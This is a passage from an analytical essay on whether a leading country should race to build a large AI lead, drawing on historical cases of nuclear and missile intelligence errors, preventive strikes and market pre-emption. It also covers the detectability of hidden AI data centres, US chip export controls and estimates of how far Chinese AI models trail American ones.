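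An advocate of speed can answer that Germany might have made the same effort, and that a leader who waited for proof could have learned the truth too late. This is a good argument for starting the project, but it does not explain why the evidence of 1944 changed so little.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American analysts had to guess how quickly it would deploy missiles able to reach the United States. In 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 500 of these missiles by 1961 or 1962. Early in 1960 they expected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap".

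The missile gap was in America's favour. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 it had covered enough of the Soviet Union for analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. The true number seems to have been about four. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In models of secret arming, a rival wants to look weaker than it is, but a rival that is far behind may want to look stronger.

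The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Poor information is only part of the explanation, since the Kennedy administration settled on most of these numbers after the satellites had corrected the estimate. As in 1944, the build-up continued after the reason for it had gone. The air force wanted far more missiles, and Congress expected a big increase.

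In October 1961 the US government announced that it was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear arms. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly as a cheap way to narrow the gap. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles so quickly that it overtook the American number around 1970. American analysts, who had earlier overestimated Soviet missile forces, underestimated this buildup. Defense Secretary McNamara said in 1965 that Soviet leaders had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to catch up, and for several years official forecasts of Soviet deployment were too low. The American lead may have helped Kennedy in the Cuban crisis, but it did not make the Soviet Union stop competing.

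### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The American mistake about Iraq grew partly out of an earlier one. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors had largely missed an extensive secret nuclear programme there. Its discovery left American analysts determined not to be fooled again. It also led to an agreement that gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection tends to improve in bursts after crises.

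In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November and reported in March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government and its allies sent after the invasion to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about whether Iraq still had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran.

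Sanctions and inspections had therefore worked much better than American analysts believed. In the 1940s, their predecessors had made the opposite mistake by trusting the uranium embargo too much. Because the errors ran in both directions, a leader can't correct its estimates simply by raising or lowering its trust in its restrictions.

Some officials also thought the stakes made accuracy less important. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in 2001 that the United States should respond to even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

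The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis. It had no single clear effect on other would-be nuclear powers. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, after talks that had begun before the invasion. North Korea, which had already left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, said the war showed that only a strong deterrent could keep a country safe. It tested a bomb in 2006.

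### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected three years later and said the whole programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

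This is the strongest historical evidence for premise 2. A superpower hid a very large weapons programme for more than 15 years from a rival that was watching it closely. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is weaker evidence for building a large lead. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek recalled that he and his Soviet colleagues thought this was a trick and believed they were racing a hidden American programme. There was no such programme, and more American military power would hardly have reassured them. Ignorance of the Soviet programme did leave Western countries poorly prepared for an attack, but vaccines and better disease surveillance would have addressed that more directly than a larger lead.

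### Finding a hidden AI project

As with those Soviet laboratories, an outsider may be unable to tell what a data centre is used for, because the same building can serve customers or train a dangerous model. A large data centre is itself hard to hide, though. Published estimates usually give the size of project that could escape notice, but seldom the probability of detecting a project.

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) measures each site's size in "H100-equivalents", named after an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The first three columns below follow its analysis. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long each site would take to perform 10²⁵ operations if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Outsiders think OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4.

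| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

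Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner isn't trying to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower limit comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from public sources, is more cautious. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that its own search could miss many sites under 100 megawatts.

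Counting chips also limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million for any hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has located the data centres that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Smuggling also makes the count less reliable. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites press reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China in 2024. Most presumably went to ordinary businesses, but together they would be enough for a site of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

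Power use is also a weaker sign of a large AI site than it seems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A government could therefore run a large site without drawing on the public grid. They also report that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same amount of computing would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what Clymer's classifier could find.

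The owner could also scatter the work across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper, estimates that under a proposed treaty restricting AI training, an illicit project would need roughly $441 million to train a model on the scale of Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1-405B, and several billion dollars for one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Such purchases attract financial investigators' attention, and more sites mean more staff who might talk. Inspectors who found one site could also find evidence of the others. The expense and the risk of detection would stop most companies and terrorist groups, but probably not a determined major power.

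The most optimistic figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped with the writing, reports the group's estimate that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also reports that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures assume an agreement under which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. They are weak evidence of what American intelligence could find in China without such an agreement.

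A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying calculation. The group thinks that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might still have ambiguous evidence, as they did about Iraq. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

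Better algorithms gradually weaken all these methods. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, and the cooling equipment for 1,200 would look like a supermarket's. Hardware that is already hidden would also become more useful, even if its owner bought no more chips.

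However, the leader can use better algorithms too, and it has far more chips. A hidden project with 1% of the world's computing power might one day reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, but it would be unlikely to overtake a leader that was still running at full speed. The exception would be a breakthrough that made computing power much less important, which satellites could not detect. Premise 2 is therefore quite plausible if the threat is a hidden project reaching a fixed level of danger, and much less plausible if the threat is one overtaking the leader. A larger lead helps mainly against being overtaken.

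### Models that companies keep to themselves

A project can stay hidden without a secret building, because companies train and use models before they sell them, and outsiders usually judge a company by what it has released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its best model was better than anything the public could test. Spies who broke into the company could have learned of the model or stolen it months before customers knew it existed.

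The gap could grow if AI starts to do much of the research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the EA Forum, says a company might plausibly want to keep such an acceleration secret if it could produce extremely powerful systems within months. The essay also lists the usual objections: the company might need to serve many customers to improve its models, employees might leak, foreign agencies would probably find out, and the energy use would be obvious. The energy objection is the weakest, because a company that already runs enormous data centres can switch them from serving customers to research without building anything. Epoch admits that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it or how much.

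*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an electricity meter installed at a datacentre, outside the chips, can detect training that an operator has disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. The method works for synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and inspectors need permission to install the meter.

Governments have seldom demanded much information about unreleased models. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to notify the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order did not require particular tests, or a report when a model showed a specific capability. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For an American government-run AGI project, she recommends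 reports at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. If the same rules applied to private companies, the government would know more about their progress, which it needs to know to judge the size of the American lead.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In the German and Soviet missile cases, American analysts knew roughly what the rival could do but misjudged what it had chosen to do. The debate over China is similar. Participants agree that China has capable laboratories and plenty of money, but they disagree about whether its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

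Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story of a race with China is largely an American creation. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he adds that the real race is among companies, most of them American.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, traces how companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the armed forces, warned of Chinese progress and asked for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive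 told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

The argument has spread well beyond these companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements from both parties in Congress that the United States has to beat China, and describes how the race became a reason to avoid regulating AI at home.

The companies' motive to exaggerate doesn't make them wrong, and others believed in the race too. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials brought up China in every private briefing, where they had less reason to speak for effect. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, financed two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy towards China. The article is somewhat more credible because it partly criticises its own funder's work.

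Chinese statements about AI suggest different aims. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services, and it sets targets for how widely people use AI but none for reaching AGI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found Chinese officials concerned about AI producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information, while a few leading academics worried about larger dangers. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humankind might have been better off never discovering uranium. Such worries do not prove restraint, because the heads of American laboratories have issued similar warnings while building faster.

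Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the aim was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. If such statements count as racing when Americans make them, they should count in China too. But they don't show that the Chinese government has the same goal, and executives in both countries have an incentive to impress investors.

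The state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI, and the Chinese government has advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counts 856 organisations involved in building Chinese AI data centres, at least 88 of which had ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. It projects far more computing power than official targets call for. Both publishers have an interest in the subject, since Strider sells intelligence on foreign competitors and SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, campaigns for the United States to stay ahead.

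The Chinese military is also buying AI. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of its procurement documents and finds that the military is acquiring American chips, as well as models that developers trained on American chips or copied from American models. So there is real rivalry in military AI, but most armies would buy existing models to improve their planning or their drones, whether or not their governments believed in superintelligence.

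More than 800 organisations are building data centres, some of them for ordinary business use. This doesn't look much like a Manhattan Project, because a government racing to superintelligence would probably give its best chips to one or two laboratories. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022 to pool computing power across the country, which could make that easier. The network could also help small firms rent idle machines.

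Allison and Herzog use a distinction from the study of nuclear weapons that fits this evidence better than "racing" or "not racing". Some states sprint openly for a bomb, some hide their work, and others hedge by building up the ability under cover of a civilian programme and putting off the decision. China's public record in AI looks most like hedging, and if China is hedging, spies can't find out whether it will race because its government hasn't decided.

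## Statistical studies of dominance, balancing and prevention

### Unequal pairs of countries

If strength discourages rivals, very unequal pairs of countries should fight less often than equal ones. The political scientist Stuart Bremer tested this in 1992 on nearly every pair of countries in every year from 1816 to 1965, or about 200,000 pair-years. A new war broke out in fewer than 100 of them. After allowing for other differences, he found that war was less likely when one country had more than ten times the other's capabilities, although a shared border or an alliance mattered more. Most other studies of pairs also find that a large gap in capabilities is associated with peace, but some do not.

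This is real support for a large lead, and because Bremer also counted the years without war, his data don't have the bias of a collection of famous arms races. But some of the peace may mean only that the weaker country gave way. The data count a province surrendered without a fight as peace, and countries behind in AI fear being forced into that kind of concession.

Most of Bremer's unequal pairs had also been unequal for a long time, often because one country was much bigger, so they are little help in judging what happens while a leader is opening up a gap. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied changes in power in *The War Ledger* (1980), using 20 cases of competition among the strongest states between about 1860 and 1975. In ten cases the two sides were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other. Five of those ended in a major war, and none of the other ten did. This seems to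 favour never letting a rival draw level, but one side was clearly stronger in only four of the 20 cases. If every case had carried a one-in-four chance of war, there would still have been about a 32% chance of all four staying peaceful.

Bremer and many later researchers measured power with an index of population, steel, energy use, troops and military spending. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel reported in 2019 that the ratio of two countries' scores was barely better than random guessing at predicting who would win a dispute. Measurement error like this usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so a true gap in power might discourage war more than the figures suggest. Or the index may be measuring something else, such as size. For AI, nobody has an index that is even this good.

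### One superpower and many smaller states

Figures for pairs also can't show how other countries fare when one country is far ahead. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro compared three periods using the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars between states. He counted "great-power years", so one year with six great powers adds six to the total. The last column here is a further calculation from his numbers.

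| Period | Great-power years | Share spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Such wars per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 18% | 33 | 2.5 |
| 1946–1989, two | 88 | 16% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2011, one | 22 | 59% | 4 | 1.8 |

Monteiro attributes the result in the last row to small states' lack of protectors. When there were several great powers, a small state's quarrel with one of them could draw in another and become a confrontation between equals. Under a single superpower, a small state that tests the superpower's limits faces it alone.

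The 59% figure covers 22 years of one country's history and four wars: Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. It gives a year of bombing Kosovo the same weight as a year of the Second World War. Counted by decade, wars involving a great power were less common after 1990 than before 1945, though more common than during the Cold War. The Cold War comparison also combines a fairly belligerent United States with a Soviet Union that seldom fought other states directly. If Monteiro's three wars for that period are Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, the United States was at war in about 13 of the 44 years, or 30%. On that count, the share of years it spent at war still roughly doubled after 1990.

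Wohlforth (2012), whose theory Monteiro was criticising, replied that the period of American dominance was "The Most Peaceful. Ever." He was describing the whole world, using measures such as the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, and he wrote ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He added that the long fights against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan made up well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990, and that a theory about relations between states doesn't obviously explain such fights.

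The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Monteiro agrees that dominance rules out war between great powers. A later study by Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, compared American threats, displays and uses of force in 1945–1990 with those after 1990. Their models allowed for the tendency of one intervention to lead to others. Interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990, although Hägerdal and colleagues caution that the same may not hold for conflict in general. The study covers only one country and one change from two superpowers to one, so it can't fully separate the effect of dominance from everything else that changed around 1990.

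For AI, the finding matters most to countries that nobody currently regards as competitors. A leader worried about unseen rivals has to watch these countries too, and each clash with one of them gives the others a reason to want some deterrent of their own. This counts against premise 4 (expansion prevents more rivals than it creates) even if the other great powers do not react.

Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* also argues that the United States can keep its military lead for long only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. On that view, a leader could safely expand its own forces but would endanger its lead by trying to hold back a rival's economy. Plans to deny China computing power come close to holding back its economy, since hospitals and factories use the same chips as armies.

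### Balancing on land and at sea

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of alliances and found that great powers in Europe frequently formed coalitions against a dominant land power, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with it became larger and more common. The naval findings conflict with a common reading of balance-of-power theory, that great powers nearly always unite against the strongest of them.

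Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to the aims of land and sea powers. A dominant army can take its neighbours' territory, whereas sea powers have cared more about access to markets than about conquering other great powers. They therefore do not find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. The Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power* reproduces a passage according to which the wealth that supports a navy also tended to attract allies. This matters for AI because an AI lead would probably bring wealth before it brought military power.

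The five centuries of evidence include very few leading sea powers. Historians of naval power usually list Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Many of Britain's allies joined it because they feared France, so the threat from a nearby land power may explain their choice better than anything reassuring about the British navy. The pattern also has exceptions, since France, Spain and the Netherlands all went to war with Britain while it was fighting its American colonies.

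An AI leader today looks more like a sea power than a land power. It earns money by selling access to models and data centres, it benefits from customers abroad, and a lead in AI doesn't by itself put soldiers on anyone's border. If that continued, the historical record would give it some reason to expect more partners than enemies. Amodei's "entente" of democracies is roughly a sea power's strategy.

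An AI leader resembles a sea power less as its aims grow. Other great powers could live with British naval supremacy because Britain had a small army and could not march on Paris or Moscow. An AI lead meant to disarm a nuclear rival, or to disable its power grid from a distance, would threaten great powers at home, as the armies of Louis XIV and Napoleon did. Denying inputs to rivals also removes the market access that made sea powers tolerable. A government that wants to be treated like a sea power while seeking a decisive strategic advantage is relying on others not to notice the difference, or not to believe that the advantage is achievable.

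### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

A leader that can't discourage a rival might try to destroy its programme. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly, and wartime attacks delayed it less because the bombers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

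Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to the time of writing, both by Israel: the 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and the 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work at one site. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to be harder to attack because it had learned from those cases and spread its facilities out. An AI developer that expects sabotage can also spread out its work, which is much easier to move than a reactor.

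Advocates of preventive action can find a better argument in the list of attacks and near-attacks that Fuhrmann compiled in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The attacks on states without nuclear weapons hit the German, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian programmes, none of which had produced a bomb when he wrote. Governments considered attacking programmes in China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea but held back, and all six countries built nuclear weapons.

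However, attackers don't choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann notes that the United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and that India feared condemnation if it bombed Pakistan. Programmes that were hard to attack probably had a better chance of succeeding anyway. Among the countries that were attacked, Germany had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and Iraq lost a war in 1991 and then faced years of inspections.

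Osirak is the most disputed case. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi programme and concluded that before the raid it lacked direction and firm political backing. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to misuse. Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret programme to enrich uranium. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece that relies on her findings, says this programme brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than its earlier work would have suggested.

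If she is right, Israel's attack replaced a program that inspectors could visit with one they largely missed until after the Gulf War. This is about the worst result an attack can have for a leader that fears unseen rivals, because it makes it more likely that a rival could get close unnoticed (premise 2).

Israel's defenders can reasonably reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, and that France, its main supplier, refused to help again. Enriching uranium in secret was slow and expensive, whereas a working reactor would at least have given Iraqi scientists experience and perhaps some plutonium. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which could have led Saddam to expand the programme even without the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about timing and personnel makes it likely that the raid changed the programme's form and urgency. It is less certain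 that Iraq would have stayed further from a bomb if the raid had not happened.

Syria did not respond as Iraq had. It bulldozed the site at al-Kibar and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor, though civil war began less than four years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites. In the following months, inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before, whatever the damage.

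Improving intelligence and slowing rivals down may not solve this problem. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, presents a model and supporting case evidence suggesting that better monitoring of nuclear programmes, or policies that delay such programmes, can encourage countries to start one. One plausible reason is that a government confident of catching a rival in time sees less need to offer it a deal.

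*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking another's nuclear facilities. A history of violent conflict between the two countries made this much more likely. Another team reran the analysis and got the same estimate, but didn't test it on new cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers as earlier scholars had supposed. States accepted serious consequences when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons. Leaders who believe that losing the AI race means domination would presumably do the same, although retaliation by a nuclear power could be far more destructive than anything most of these attackers risked.

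### Firms that overbuild

Economists have tested entry deterrence more directly, because companies record their capacity and how much of it they use. In 1987 Marvin Lieberman published a study of 38 chemical products over the decades after the Second World War. The theory predicts that incumbents will build spare capacity before newcomers arrive and keep more of it than ordinary business requires, but he found that they rarely did. Most spare capacity existed because demand fluctuated and chemical plants are built in large units. In a companion study, he found that incumbents in concentrated industries tended to build faster after a newcomer entered, apparently to keep it small.

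Lieberman could measure capacity but not motives, so he could not distinguish a plant built partly to deter competitors from one built to meet demand in a good year. Pankaj Ghemawat's 1984 study of DuPont gives more evidence about motives. DuPont made titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and paper, by a process that used cheap ore. In the early 1970s, the price of its competitors' ore rose and environmental rules made their other main process more expensive. DuPont responded by planning to build enough capacity to supply most of the growth in American demand before anyone else could. Its market share rose from about 30% to over 40% by the late 1970s, and several competitors cancelled or postponed expansions.

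DuPont's expansion is a rare documented case of a leader building to pre-empt rivals and getting much of what it wanted. But DuPont had a large cost advantage that its competitors could not easily copy, so they might have held back even if it had built less. Demand also grew more slowly than DuPont expected, which discouraged every producer, including DuPont, from building. DuPont also did not keep the industry to itself, and decades later Chinese producers built more capacity than those of any other country.

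An AI company with a secret method that halves its costs could perhaps repeat DuPont's success against other companies. That success is a weaker guide to rivalry between governments, which can lose more by dropping out. DuPont's competitors also couldn't bomb its new plant, as a rival state might, and the law limited what DuPont could do to them. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, brought a case against the company over its expansion and dismissed it in 1980. No regulator can promise a weaker state that a stronger one will compete fairly, so the weaker state has more reason to arm in advance.

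### Rivals that never started

Success is hard to count in all these studies. Suppose 20 governments consider starting a major AI programme. The leader's strength persuades 15 to give up the idea and frightens the other five into doubling their effort. A researcher who studies active programmes will find only the five rivals that were provoked. The data would look the same if the other 15 governments had never been interested.

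Bremer's method avoids part of this problem by including pairs of states that never fought, but he counted wars, and a rival can arm for years without fighting one. The problem affects the lists of attacks on nuclear facilities more. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a credible threat of attack works best when the weaker state never starts a programme, and such a state would not appear on any list of targets. Ghemawat could identify some of the missing rivals because companies had announced plants they then didn't build, but governments seldom announce a weapons programme before starting it.

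The political scientist Nicholas Miller addressed this problem in a 2014 study of American sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons. The sanctions mostly failed against the countries they were imposed on, but Miller looked instead at which countries started weapons programmes in the first place. After American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. Those that still did tended to be isolated already, which is why sanctioning them achieved so little. Some of the dependent countries also had American protection and so less need for a bomb, but the pattern is still good evidence that a leader can prevent rivals without leaving much trace in the record.

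But in Miller's account, the threat worked on countries that traded with the United States and wanted to keep doing so. This matters for AI because a country that has already lost access to American chips has less to fear from such a threat.

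## AI competition since 2022 as a test

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips. American companies have since installed more AI computing power than the rest of the world combined. The United States, as the leading country, has therefore tried both forms of pre-emptive concentration, denial and expansion, against a known rival. The results are evidence on premise 3 (a leader can keep its lead) and premise 4 (expansion prevents more rivals than it creates).

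### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, describes the first rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making slightly weaker versions that stayed just within the limits, and in October 2023 the bureau restricted those too. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that the December 2024 rules added high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

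In its last days in office, the Biden administration went much further. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have required a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere, and would have controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced models. It would also have capped sales to many friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. The rule shows how broad controls can become when a leader can't identify the rival it wants to hold back. The Trump administration shelved the rule in May 2025, around the time companies were due to start complying, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what replaced it. Nobody knows whether the diffusion rule would have sent buyers to Chinese suppliers, as its critics predicted.

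Policy towards China itself then changed direction several times. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. The conditions included independent testing, a 25% tariff and a limit on shipments to China of half the number that went to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

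That same week the administration closed the largest legal way around the controls, which was for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia. The new rule, in effect since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for their own purchases, though American companies operating there can avoid this by reporting what they receive. Even this narrower policy affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that do not already have approval.

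The United States has not applied denial consistently enough for a clean test. It left the rental route open for four years, and for most of 2026 it licensed sales of a fairly powerful chip. Supporters can argue that nobody has tried strict controls yet. But a strategy has to work as governments actually carry it out, and US chip companies put pressure on the government throughout.

### The American build-out

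Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the equipment in them, and planned to spend far more in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

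Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country with a seventh of another's computing power is a little over two years behind. This is a rough estimate of how far behind Chinese models would be if computing power decided everything, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How far behind Chinese models are

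Chinese models are much closer than two years. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from November 2026, gives a similar figure. Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* and Epoch offer two more measures:

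| Estimate | Date | Chinese models behind by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's *AI Index* | March 2026 | 2.7% | Users' votes between two anonymous answers |
| DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | About 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
| Researchers in both countries, according to Mint | November 2026 | About 6 months | Not specified |
| Epoch's capabilities index | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Many public tests combined |
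| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | 16 tests, some of them private |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On public graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test the scores were 44% and 78%, and on difficult hacking challenges they were about 32% and 71%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a gap of only a few points can reflect many months of progress.

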